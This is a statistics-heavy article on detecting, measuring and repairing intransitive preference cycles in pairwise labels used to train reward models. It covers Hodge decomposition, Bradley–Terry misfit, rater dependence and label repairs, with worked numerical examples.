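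In the twenty-label example all three links are above one half, so the statistic is zero and a cycle remains possible. If A had instead beaten C by 15 to 5, the statistic would be 5.2, which is above the cut-off of 4.23 and would establish transitivity. A win by 14 to 6 would give only 3.3. These results are approximate, because the cut-off comes from large-sample theory and Toyoda's simulations start at 100 labels per pair. The test also needs the same number of independent labels on every pair. Close contests need many labels here too. A recorded share of 55 per cent takes about 420 labels to reach the cut-off by itself.

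The choice of null hypothesis should depend on what the team plans to do. It should require strong evidence of a cycle before deleting labels for forming one, and strong evidence of transitivity before relying on a single ranking. Our example, with twenty labels per pair, doesn't provide strong evidence of either.

A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one model than under another, so it can favour either model or neither. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015), a commentary on an experiment of the same name, used Bayes factors to reanalyse the choices of 30 people who had compared each pair of five lotteries 20 times. The original experimenters' index had classed 18 of them as intransitive. The Bayes factors favoured models that allow intransitivity for 7 people and transitive models for 14, and were inconclusive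 for the other 9.

The estimated probability of a cycle depends on the prior. In the twenty-label example, if each pair's true share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the prior probability of a cycle is 25 per cent, and the labels raise it to about 67 per cent. If the prior probability is 5 per cent, with the same assumptions otherwise, the labels raise it to about 24 per cent.

### Testing many prompts at once

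Testing each of 300 prompts at the 5 per cent level will reject Bradley–Terry for about 15 of them even if the model fits them all. One remedy is to divide the level by the number of tests, which gives a cut-off of 0.00017. This stricter test would still detect the departure in the twenty-label example, which has a p-value of 0.00003, but it would miss most real departures.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest that is at most 5 per cent times its rank divided by the number of tests, and flags the prompts with that p-value or a smaller one. When the tests are independent, this keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged prompts that are false alarms, at or below 5 per cent. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, which tested several sets of choices for transitivity, reports the same qualitative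 results when controlling the false discovery rate.

To check only whether scores fit the dataset as a whole, a team can add up the prompts' deviances instead. With four responses and all pairs compared, each prompt has three degrees of freedom, so 300 prompts have 900, and the 5 per cent cut-off is about 970. This test can detect a widespread misfit even when no single prompt has enough labels to show it, but it does not identify which prompts are responsible. With only a few labels per pair, the cut-off should again come from simulation.

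The most cyclic-looking triples have to be tested on new labels, because reusing the labels that singled them out makes noise look like a real cycle. If an audit flags 30 triples, collecting 83 new labels for each of the three pairs in every triple takes 7,470 labels, less than half of the 18,000 in the original audit.

Basketball results show why a detected cycle needs checking. Singh and Davidov rejected a pure score model in all nine NBA seasons they analysed. But a team they identified as part of a cycle in one season had only a 51 per cent chance of being identified again the next, compared with 39 per cent for other teams. Teams change between seasons, but noise probably also accounts for some of the turnover, because their method counted any majority cycle, even one with tied links.

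### Labels that share a rater or a judge

All the sample sizes above assume independent labels. If the same people label a pair repeatedly, their answers resemble each other and carry less information than the count suggests. With $N$ labels on a pair, $k$ from each rater, and a correlation of $\rho$ between two answers from the same rater, the effective number is

$$\frac{N}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

If four raters give 20 labels each, and labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.3, the 80 labels carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. A team that treated all 80 as independent could easily conclude that a cycle is general when it exists only among those four raters.

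Dependence between pairs can have the opposite effect. Suppose many raters each label all three pairs once and each follows a consistent ranking. Every rater then supports one or two links of a given cycle, so the totals around the loop vary less than they would with independent labels. If all six rankings are equally common, the variance is a third of what the Bradley–Terry deviance test assumes, and the test becomes too conservative. The binomial tests of single links are still valid because each rater contributes only one label per link.

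Resampling raters instead of labels can handle both problems. The analyst draws raters at random with replacement, keeps all the labels of each rater drawn, and recalculates the sum of log-odds around the loop. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the sum depends on who happened to do the labelling. The method needs rater identities and a reasonable number of raters, since three or five provide too little variety to resample.

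If an AI judge always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a comparison adds no information. A cycle in its answers is real for that judge and that exact prompt, but it might not persist under a different wording or presentation order. Repeated labels are informative when a judge's answers vary randomly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran a test of this kind on language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In nearly all cases, they rejected the hypothesis that a model's preferences came from a single noisy order, even when they held the wording and presentation order fixed. However, their statistic measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without a cycle.

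## Measuring the cyclic part with Hodge decomposition

With enough labels, a test will reject Bradley–Terry even when scores fit almost perfectly, so a team also needs to know how large the misfit is. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) measure it by splitting pairwise preference strengths into a part that scores explain and a part that runs in cycles. This split is a Hodge decomposition, and the ranking method built on it is called HodgeRank.

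### Fitting the scores

First turn each pair's labels into a signed strength $Y_{ij}$, here the log-odds of preferring response $i$ to response $j$, so that $Y_{ji} = -Y_{ij}$. Give the pair a weight $w_{ij}$, usually its number of labels. Then look for the scores whose differences come closest to the strengths:

$$\min_s \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij})^2.$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one linear equation per response:

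$$\sum_j w_{ij}(s_i - s_j) = \sum_j w_{ij} Y_{ij}.$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so by convention the scores sum to zero. If raters compared all pairs among $n$ responses equally often, the solution is $s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j Y_{ij}$, which can be computed by hand.

The remainder, $R_{ij} = Y_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)$, is the part of $Y_{ij}$ that the scores don't account for. Moving everything in the equation above to one side shows that $\sum_j w_{ij}R_{ij} = 0$ for every response $i$. If we picture the weighted remainder $w_{ij}R_{ij}$ as a current along the arrows of the comparison graph, as much flows into each response as flows out. The current can therefore only go round in loops, which is why the remainder counts as the cyclic part.

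The same equation makes the two parts orthogonal, meaning that they don't overlap. Take any scores $t$ at all, multiply their differences by the remainder, and collect the terms for each response:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}(t_i - t_j)R_{ij} = \sum_i t_i \sum_j w_{ij}R_{ij} = 0.$$

No set of scores can therefore explain any of the remainder. As with the sides of a right-angled triangle, the squares add up:

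$$\sum w_{ij}Y_{ij}^2 = \sum w_{ij}(s_i - s_j)^2 + \sum w_{ij}R_{ij}^2.$$

The cyclic share is the last term divided by the left-hand side. It runs from 0, when scores reproduce every strength, to 1, when the best-fitting scores are all equal. Jiang and colleagues found a share of 0 for the logarithms of the exchange rates between seven currencies, which means that nobody can profit by trading them in a loop.

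### The twenty-label example

The log-odds in the twenty-label example are 2.197 for A over B (18 to 2), 1.386 for B over C (16 to 4) and 0.201 for C over A (11 to 9). They add up to 3.784 around the loop, whereas score differences would add up to zero. With equal weights, least squares divides the 3.784 equally among the three links, giving each a cyclic part of 1.261.

| Preference | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
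|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.197 | 0.936 | 1.261 |
| B over C | 1.386 | 0.125 | 1.261 |
| C over A | 0.201 | −1.061 | 1.261 |

The scores are about 0.67 for A, −0.27 for B and −0.40 for C. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order but different gaps, because it weighs errors in win rates instead of log-odds. The squared log-odds total 6.79, of which the cyclic part makes up 4.77, or about 70 per cent.

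A beats C in 45 per cent of the labels, but A's score is 1.06 higher than C's, which implies that A wins about 74 per cent of the time. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that A is clearly best and B slightly better than C. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. When it is large, they see no reason to treat the scores as more informative than the cycles.

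A large cyclic share doesn't guarantee a cycle. If two labels changed sides, so that A beat C by 11 to 9, the majorities would follow the order A, B, C with no cycle, yet the share would only fall to 56 per cent. For three responses with equal weights, a cycle is impossible when the share is below one third and certain when it is above two thirds. In between, whether there is a cycle depends on how the strengths are distributed.

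The share also does not measure how strong the preferences are. In the three-response example, each link has log-odds of log 2, the best scores are all zero, and the cyclic share is 100 per cent. The share would still be 100 per cent if each link were at 51 per cent, a cycle that hardly matters, so the absolute size of the cyclic part is worth reporting too. When preferences are close to even, the average training loss that no scalar reward can avoid is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. This rule came within about ten per cent of the real figure in Xing's analysis of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. For the two-thirds cycle, the rule gives 0.060 and the exact value is 0.057. For the 51 per cent cycle, it gives 0.0002. The rule is less accurate for lopsided preferences. In the twenty-label example, it gives 0.20 when the true figure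 is 0.14.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove a lower bound of the same kind in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The bound averages the squared loop sums over triples of responses, with less weight on triples that contain a near-unanimous pair. It holds for any reward that never predicts a stronger preference between two responses than the raters have.

### Curl and harmonic parts

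When some pairs have no labels, the cyclic part divides into a curl part and a harmonic part. The curl part consists of cycles around triangles, which are sets of three responses with all three pairs compared. The harmonic part consists of longer loops that triangles don't fill in. Score differences add up to zero around every triangle, and *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) shows that this is enough to make the score, curl and harmonic parts orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total sum of squares.

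Suppose four responses form a ring in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. The least-squares scores are all zero, so the preference data is entirely cyclic. Nobody compared A with C or B with D, so there are no triangles, the curl part is zero, and the cyclic part is entirely harmonic. Every link has the same remainder, so the remainders don't show which comparison is the odd one out. The sixteen-response ring in Nemotron 3 Nano has the same property.

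Suppose raters also compare A with C, and two thirds prefer A. This comparison divides the ring into two triangles. The log-odds around A, B and C add up to 0.69, and these three preferences are consistent with an order. Around A, C and D they add up to 2.08, and the preferences form a cycle. Any cyclic pattern on the five pairs is a combination of the two triangles, so the harmonic part is now zero.

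The inconsistency remains. The cyclic share is still 90 per cent, but all of it is now curl. A different result for A against C could not have removed it, because that comparison enters the two triangles with opposite signs and cancels when we add their sums. The total is always 2.77, the same as around the original ring. The extra comparison does locate the cycle. If raters had preferred C to A instead, the cycle would have been among A, B and C.

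The set of compared pairs thus determines whether a harmonic part can exist, regardless of what raters said. Okahara and colleagues note that the harmonic part is always zero when all pairs have labels, or when every loop of four or more responses includes two that are not adjacent in the loop but were also compared directly.

### Which parts of a ranking to trust

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl part with a small harmonic part makes a ranking unreliable in its details but reliable in its broad order. They give the example of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A large harmonic part is more serious because the conflict runs through long chains of comparisons and may affect items far apart in the ranking.

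This is a rule of thumb for large, incomplete datasets such as film ratings, and it is easy to misapply to preference data. If a prompt has four responses and raters compared all six pairs, the harmonic part is always zero, so a zero there is not evidence that the top-ranked response really beats the bottom-ranked one. In the twenty-label example, the cyclic part is all curl, yet it overturns the preference between the responses ranked first and last.

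For a specific pair, a better guide is Jiang and colleagues' relative curl, which is a third of a triangle's loop sum divided by the pair's score difference. They treat a ranking as doubtful wherever the absolute value exceeds 1. In the twenty-label example it is 1.35 for A over B, 10.1 for B over C and −1.19 for C over A, so all three rankings count as doubtful. But a positive value means that the cyclic part and the scores favour the same response, as they do for A over B, where raters chose A 18 times in 20. Only a value below −1 means that raters preferred the response with the lower score.

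Jiang and colleagues tried this on six films from Netflix's ratings data. Only two relative curls, 3.6 and 4.1, exceeded 1, and both involved *Witness* and *October Sky*. The order of those two films also depended on how the researchers turned ratings into preference strengths, which supports the idea that relative curl identifies where a ranking is unreliable.

### Choices that change the answer

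Besides log-odds, preference strength can be measured by the win margin, which is the share of labels for one response minus the share for the other, or by the sign of the majority alone. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) lists two more options: the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, and the angular transform, which takes the arcsine of the win margin. The table gives the cyclic share of the twenty-label example under each measure, before and after the two labels are flipped.

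| Preference strength | C beats A, 11 to 9 | A beats C, 11 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 70% | 56% |
| Thurstone–Mosteller | 71% | 56% |
| Angular transform | 72% | 56% |
| Win margin | 74% | 56% |
| Majority sign | 100% | 11% |

The first four hardly differ, but with signs, changing two labels out of sixty can move the result from one extreme to the other. Signs also never give a cyclic share of zero, even for a perfectly consistent ranking. The share for such a ranking of three responses is 11 per cent, because with signs, A beats C by the same amount as it beats B. The share is 17 per cent for four responses and approaches one third as the set grows. Log-odds are the natural choice for a reward model because only they give a cyclic part of exactly zero when Bradley–Terry holds.

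The ratios vary more for the film data, where Jiang and colleagues report 0.77 from differences in star ratings, 1.15 from ratios of ratings and 0.30 from win margins. (Their stated formula can't produce 1.15, because it never gives a ratio above 1.) They call the ranking with the lowest ratio the best, but it orders three pairs of films differently from a film review site, while the ranking from rating differences orders two pairs differently. The extra disagreement is over films one point apart on the review site, so it doesn't prove much, but a low cyclic share clearly doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

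If one response in a pair wins every label, its log-odds are infinite, so Xing adds one half to each count before taking the logarithm. In the twenty-label example, this changes the share by less than one percentage point. But if A had beaten B by 20 to 0, adding one half to each count would give a share of 58 per cent, while adding one tenth would give 52 per cent. With only one label per pair, every pair is unanimous, so all the smoothed log-odds have the same size and the result is the same as using signs.

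Weighting each pair by its number of labels can change the ranking even when raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose raters give ten times as many labels to C against A and split them in the same proportion, 110 to 90. The weighted fit must then match the near-tie between A and C more closely, which pushes almost all of the misfit onto the other two pairs. The ranking changes from A, B, C to C, A, B, and the cyclic share rises from 70 to 95 per cent. It is safer to collect equal numbers of labels, or to use equal weights when describing what raters prefer. Weights are more useful for testing. If each pair's weight is one over the sampling variance of its log-odds, the weighted cyclic part of the original example is 13.4, the square of the 3.7 standard errors from the previous section's quick check.

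**Squared or absolute error.** With least squares, one odd pair can distort all the scores. Suppose four responses have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and all six pairwise comparisons match those scores except one, in which the last response beats the first by 1 instead of losing by 3. Least squares then ties the first response with the second and the third with the fourth. Minimising the sum of absolute errors recovers the true scores and assigns the whole error to the odd pair. Jiang and colleagues offer this version for data with outliers, though it requires solving a linear programme. *Robust HodgeRank* likewise models the data as scores plus a few large outliers. The method needs enough other comparisons to outweigh the odd one. With three equally weighted responses, every way of dividing the loop sum among the links has the same total absolute error, so the answer is not unique.

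### How much of the share is noise

Random variation in the labels never cancels exactly around a loop, so real data always have a positive cyclic share. If raters have no preferences, the average share equals the number of independent loops divided by the number of compared pairs. When all pairs have equal numbers of labels, this average is 33 per cent for three responses, 50 per cent for four and 75 per cent for eight. A share of 50 per cent could therefore come from guessing on a prompt with four responses, but is well below the average for guessing with eight.

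Noise produces a smaller cyclic share when labelers have real preferences. If the Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the twenty-label example were exactly right, twenty labels per pair would still give an average cyclic share of between 10 and 15 per cent.

The remedy is to compute a reference value for the dataset by fitting Bradley–Terry, simulating labels from the fitted scores with the same number per pair, calculating the cyclic share, and repeating the simulation a few thousand times. Xing did this with 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 2,000 simulated datasets had a cyclic share as large as that of the real votes (p = 0.008). Xing needed the reference value because random guessing alone would give a cyclic share of 58 per cent on a connected graph of that size.

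Passing this check doesn't prove that anyone's values conflict. Xing's own explanation is uneven attention. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2, but most raters miss A's advantage over C because it is a subtle factual point. Their log-odds of preferring A to C might be only 0.5. The loop then adds up to 1.5 and the cyclic share is 33 per cent, although every rater agrees on the underlying order and the majority is correct on every pair. More time or better tools for raters would shrink a cyclic part like this one, but not the cycle made by the three specialists.

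### Finding a few cycles behind the share

A single percentage doesn't identify the cycles responsible. With four or more responses, the cyclic part can be written as a sum of three-response cycles in many ways. For instance, a cycle among B, C and D equals a combination of the three cycles that include A. With 20 responses there are 1,140 triples but only 171 independent cyclic patterns.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, look for the shortest list of cyclic triples that, together with the scores, fits the data. Each triple has its own strength. The procedure first estimates the cyclic part on every pair and tests which values differ from zero, controlling the false discovery rate. It then adds triples to the model in blocks, starting with those in which all three pairs tested as nonzero, until a lack-of-fit test no longer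 rejects the model. A final step can drop unnecessary triples.

In a simulation with 20 items, 30 judgements per pair and two cyclic triples, this procedure chose models of the right size on average, while the lasso, a standard method for selecting variables, chose about four times as many triples as it should have. The procedure's mean squared error was 0.72, close to the 0.69 obtained when the right triples were known in advance. Using scores alone gave an error of 6.63, and estimating each pair separately gave 6.35. With fewer judgements per pair, the procedure often missed the correct triples. Identifying the cycles takes much more data than showing that scores alone don't fit.

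In their football example, they used differences in expected goals from the 2022–23 English Premier League season, rejected a pure score model and ended up with three triples. By their estimates, two of these are cycles: Chelsea over Liverpool over Manchester United over Chelsea, and Aston Villa over Brighton over West Ham over Aston Villa. In the third, Leicester do better against Manchester City than the scores predict, but City are so much stronger that they still come out ahead, so there is no cycle. The list is tentative because each pair of teams met only twice and the lasso found no cyclic triples in the same data.

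The method is for numeric judgements on a complete graph, and Singh and Davidov only sketch a version for binary labels. It suits a leaderboard better than a prompt with four responses, which has only three independent cyclic patterns.

### Adding covariates and uncertainty

The 2026 model from Okahara and colleagues works directly with binary labels. It writes the log-odds of each pair as the sum of a score term, a cyclic term and the effect of covariates (recorded facts about the pair), and estimates all three together by Bayesian methods. A "horseshoe" prior pulls most of the cyclic part towards zero but leaves strongly supported cycles nearly unchanged. The prior also keeps the estimates finite, so unanimous pairs don't need a smoothing constant.

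The output includes an uncertainty range for each part and the probability that the preferences satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity. In simulations with ten items and twenty comparisons per pair, the model's 95 per cent intervals contained the true log-odds 92 per cent of the time. Intervals from a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model contained them only 36 per cent of the time, because they were narrow and centred on the wrong values.

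Okahara and colleagues applied it to 10,693 fights among ten canaries. The cyclic share was 43 per cent, and every posterior draw was intransitive. Two covariates, one for a male meeting a female and one for a bird meeting its own mate, together explained 82 per cent of the score part, because males usually dominated females. They explained 34 per cent of the cyclic part, where the main effect was that females tended to hold their own against their mates.

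The sex covariate could not have explained any of the cyclic part by itself, because it is the difference between one bird's value and the other's, and such differences sum to zero around a loop, just as score differences do. Likewise, in a preference dataset, the difference in length between two responses can never account for a cycle, however much raters care about length. A covariate can account for a cycle only if it depends on the pairing, such as a length difference that counts only when the two responses make the same factual claims, or a record of which response came first.

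Covariates in this model must also stay fixed for each pair. If the instructions changed halfway through labelling, or the software randomised the order of responses for each rater, the model can't use that information, and the effect may end up in the unexplained cyclic part. For pairs without labels, the model can only extrapolate from the labelled ones.

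## What happens when a scalar reward is fitted without repair

A team can find and measure a cycle and still train on the labels without repairing them. With enough labels, the fitted rewards then depend on raters' true preference probabilities and on how often raters compared each pair.

### The closest scores

Let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that raters prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be that pair's share of all comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average Bradley–Terry loss is the sum of a part that the rewards can't change and a part that measures their error:

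$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,H(p_{ij}) \;+\; \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,D\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big).$$

The first sum measures the disagreement among raters. $H(p)$ is the entropy of a choice, which is 0 when raters are unanimous and 0.69 when they split evenly. The second sum is the excess loss. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero only when they match. Training therefore finds the scalar model closest to the true preferences, with more weight on the pairs that raters compared more often.

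More labels bring the rewards closer to these best scores, but they can't make the rewards match preferences that no scores fit. Pukdee and colleagues built a synthetic set of such preferences and a Bradley–Terry set with the same best scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error of the rewards relative to the best scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on the set that no scores fit. The average error in predicted win rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points on that set, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 on the Bradley–Terry set.

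The least-squares scores of the Hodge decomposition are also the closest scores, but by squared error in log-odds. Xing proves that the two sets of scores nearly coincide when all preferences are close to even. They differ when some pairs are lopsided, because a small error in log-odds adds only about a third as much divergence at 90 per cent as near 50. The twenty-label example shows the difference.

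| Preference | Observed | Bradley–Terry fit | Least squares on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 65% | 72% |
| B over C | 80% | 55% | 53% |
| A over C | 45% | 70% | 74% |

The Bradley–Terry fit misses every pair by 25 percentage points, while least squares spreads its error evenly in log-odds instead.

The Bradley–Terry fit has an average loss of 0.65. Guessing would give 0.69, and a model that matched all three observed rates would give 0.50, so the fit achieves less than a quarter of the possible improvement. On A against C the loss is 0.82, which is worse than guessing. If the penalty weight is 0.1, as in the first section, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of producing A rather than C by more than 4,000, even though raters chose C in 11 out of 20 labels.

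### In a cycle, the sampling plan can pick the winner

In the three-response example, each response is preferred to the next in the cycle two thirds of the time. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the responses are symmetric, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). This is about 0.057 above the best possible loss of 0.637, and further training cannot reduce the gap.

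If A, B and C have equal rewards, the closed form in the first section multiplies their starting probabilities by the same factor, so training doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the starting model produced A six times as often as C, the trained model will too.

Real data will rarely be balanced enough for this. With twenty labels per pair, chance alone typically separates two of the fitted rewards by about a third of a unit. At a penalty weight of 0.1, that difference changes the odds between the two responses about thirtyfold.

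Unequal sampling has a similar effect, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't remove it. In the table, all three preferences stay at exactly two thirds, and only how often raters compare each pair changes. The last column gives the optimal policy for a starting model that produces the three responses equally often, again with a penalty weight of 0.1.

| Comparisons A–B : B–C : C–A | Rewards of A, B, C | Excess loss | Policy's shares of A, B, C |
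|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.057 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 0.13, −0.13, 0 | 0.051 | 75%, 5%, 20% |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 0.29, −0.29, 0 | 0.020 | 95%, under 1%, 5% |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | 0, 0.29, −0.29 | 0.020 | 5%, 95%, under 1% |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 0.69, 0, −0.69 | 0 | 99.9%, 0.1%, under 0.1% |

When raters compare A with B most often, the fit gets that pair roughly right at the expense of the other two pairs, and ranks A first, C second and B last. When they compare B with C most often, it ranks B first. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) makes the same point about a simple cyclic game, where the most common pairing determines which player the Bradley–Terry model ranks first.

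The excess loss falls as the ranking becomes more arbitrary. It reaches zero in the last row, where nobody compares C with A and the remaining labels contain no loop. A team that looked only at the loss would prefer that dataset to the balanced one.

### Why the order follows average win rates

When raters compare all pairs equally often, a simple rule gives the order of the fitted rewards. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means that each response's average predicted win rate equals its average true win rate:

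$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}.$$

Adding one half to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for reward models, though *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation back to Zermelo.

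In the twenty-label example, the average win rates are 67.5 per cent for A, 45 per cent for B and 37.5 per cent for C, and the fitted order is A, B, C. In the three-response example, the average win rates are all 50 per cent, so the rewards are equal.

The rule also explains how a fit can rank responses wrongly without any cycle. In Xing's example, at a moderate preference strength, A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, and B beats C 88 per cent of the time. B gets the higher reward even though it loses to A, because its average win rate is 64 per cent against A's 60. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those that divide raters, and they note the old criticism that this rewards blandness.

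Some developers reduce each pair's labels to the majority choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. In the twenty-label example, each response beats one other, so using only the majority choices replaces the order A, B, C with a three-way tie.

The average in the Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with unlimited data, the implicit rewards of a model trained by direct preference optimisation likewise follow the average win rate against responses drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

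Suppose we add a near-copy of B to the three-response cycle and compare all six pairs equally often. A now usually beats two opponents and usually loses to one, so its average win rate rises to 56 per cent, while C's falls to 44 per cent. A now ranks first, though nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. Language models often give the same answer in several wordings, so a set of sampled responses can easily contain near-copies.

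*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-copies in this way. The paper's remedy gives a response less weight when other responses are similar to it. In the example, if B and its copy share the weight of one response, all the responses get equal rewards again. The method needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and the choice of measure can change the rewards. It also addresses only one arbitrary way of breaking the cycle and leaves the cycle itself in the data.

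### What richer features change

So far, each response's score could be chosen freely. A real reward model computes scores from features, the numbers that a language model derives from the prompt and response, so two responses with the same features must get the same score. Dong and colleagues show how this constraint affects the excess loss.

For each pair, let $\tilde p$ be the average of the true win rates over all pairs that the features can't tell apart from it. For any reward computed from those features,

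$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards. The first term is the embedding loss, the information lost because the features blur responses together. The second is the agreement cost, which measures how far the rewards are from the preferences that remain visible through the features.

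The split is exact. For any predicted probability $q$, $\log(p/q)$ equals $\log(p/\tilde p) + \log(\tilde p/q)$. All pairs that look alike have the same $\tilde p$ and $q$, so averaging over them replaces the $p$ multiplying the last logarithm with $\tilde p$.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the two terms with the same two-thirds cycle and two yes-or-no features. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. A reward model given only the first feature can't distinguish A from C. B loses to A two times in three and beats C two times in three, so its average win rate against the pair is one half. Every other average is also one half, so the cycle doesn't appear in the averages, and all of the 0.057 is embedding loss. A model given both features can distinguish all three responses, but its scalar reward can't represent the cycle among them, so the loss is still 0.057 and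 all of it is now agreement cost.

This is why richer features expose more cycles. With constant features, every preference averages out to even. As the features improve, the averages move towards the true win rates, and any cycle in those rates emerges. Dong and colleagues prove that a cycle keeps at least half its original margin over 50 per cent unless the features misstate one of its links by more than half that margin. Their lower bound on lost agreement therefore rises as the embedding error falls, though the actual amount lost may not rise at every step.

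Dong and colleagues measured both terms on three sets of human judgements: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi (Sushi) and choices between chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They took the features from a pretrained sentence encoder. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that a representation can be too small or too large.

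Richer features can't raise the lowest achievable excess loss on the same data if they contain all the information in the poorer ones and the final layer can assign any score to any features, because every reward available before is still available. Embedding loss must therefore fall by at least as much as the agreement cost of the best fit rises. A higher total must have another cause, such as gradient descent stopping short of the best scores. In the runs with direct preference optimisation, the total could rise because Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed instead of retraining it for each number of dimensions. The experiments are good evidence that richer features turn embedding loss into agreement cost, but weak evidence for deliberately using poorer features.

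Repeated rounds of training don't reliably fix the problem either. When a developer updates the policy and then collects comparisons of its new responses, the mix of responses changes, and the embedding error and the frequency of cycles can go up or down. Over ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss rose.

### When the loss will not fall

A reward model's loss can stay near 0.69 because the network has learned nothing, because the responses are equally good, or because the preferences form a balanced cycle. The loss curve looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires an audit like the one described earlier.

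For each audited prompt, the team can fit a score directly to each response, without a neural network, and compare the resulting loss with the reward model's loss on the same labels. If the directly fitted scores have a much lower loss, the network has failed to learn scores that fit the labels, and better features, longer training or more varied data might help. If their loss is no lower, and is well above what disagreement among raters alone would produce, no scalar scores fit the preferences well, and a larger network won't help.

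Noise also creates a gap between the free scores and the recorded win rates. With four responses and ten labels per pair, the gap averages about 0.025 nats per label even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. That is nearly half the excess loss of the two-thirds cycle, so the team should average over many prompts before attributing the gap to cycles.

In a dataset with one pair per prompt, such as HelpSteer2, preference cycles can't cause a high training loss, because the two responses' scores can be set freely to match any win rate strictly between 0 and 1. Labels may still conflict if the network fails to distinguish similar prompts, but richer features would help with that.

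Suppose all raters have consistent rankings and all prefer one response to another. If each response has its own score, and the scores are fitted to equally sampled pairs, they will always rank the two correctly. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward computed linearly from fixed features can reverse their order, because the same few parameters must also fit every other comparison. A reward model that reverses unanimous preferences therefore probably has a problem with its features or its training, whatever cycles the data contain.

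The best available measurement is a reason to look for these other causes first. In Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, the best-fitting scores had an excess loss of about 0.0024 nats per comparison, or about 0.0009 after a rough correction for noise. The excess loss from the two-thirds cycle is about sixty times the corrected figure. However, the votes compare whole models across many prompts, so cycles on individual prompts could cancel out in the totals.

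## Removing cycles by deleting or changing labels

A team that finds a cycle can try to remove it before training, but any repair risks discarding a preference that raters really hold. The team often can't tell from the labels which comparison in the cycle is wrong, or whether any of them is.

### Six repairs for the same labels

The safest repair is to collect more labels on the weakest link, which in the twenty-label example is C over A (11 to 9). No other repair adds information. But if raters prefer C only 55 per cent of the time, a test needs about 620 labels on that pair for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from an even split. The team should fix the number of new labels in advance, because if it keeps collecting them until the cycle breaks, the cycle will eventually break even if raters are evenly split on that link.

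The other five repairs work with the labels already collected. A team can record the weakest pair as a tie, swap its winner, give it less weight, delete it, or drop every comparison within the strongly connected component. The table gives the win rates that Bradley–Terry predicts after each repair, for comparison with the recorded rates of 90, 80 and 45 per cent.

| Repair to the C–A pair | A over B | B over C | A over C |
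|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% | 70% |
| Record a tie, 10 to 10 | 67% | 57% | 73% |
| Swap the winner, so A wins 11 to 9 | 69% | 59% | 76% |
| Give the pair a tenth of its weight | 85% | 75% | 94% |
| Delete the pair | 90% | 80% | 97% |
| Drop the whole component | no labels left | no labels left | no labels left |

In this example, deletion distorts the comparison between A and C far more than reversal does. The 20 labels for that pair, of which C won 11 and A won 9, were the only direct evidence that the two are close. Without them, the model's estimate depends entirely on the other two pairs, which together favor A.

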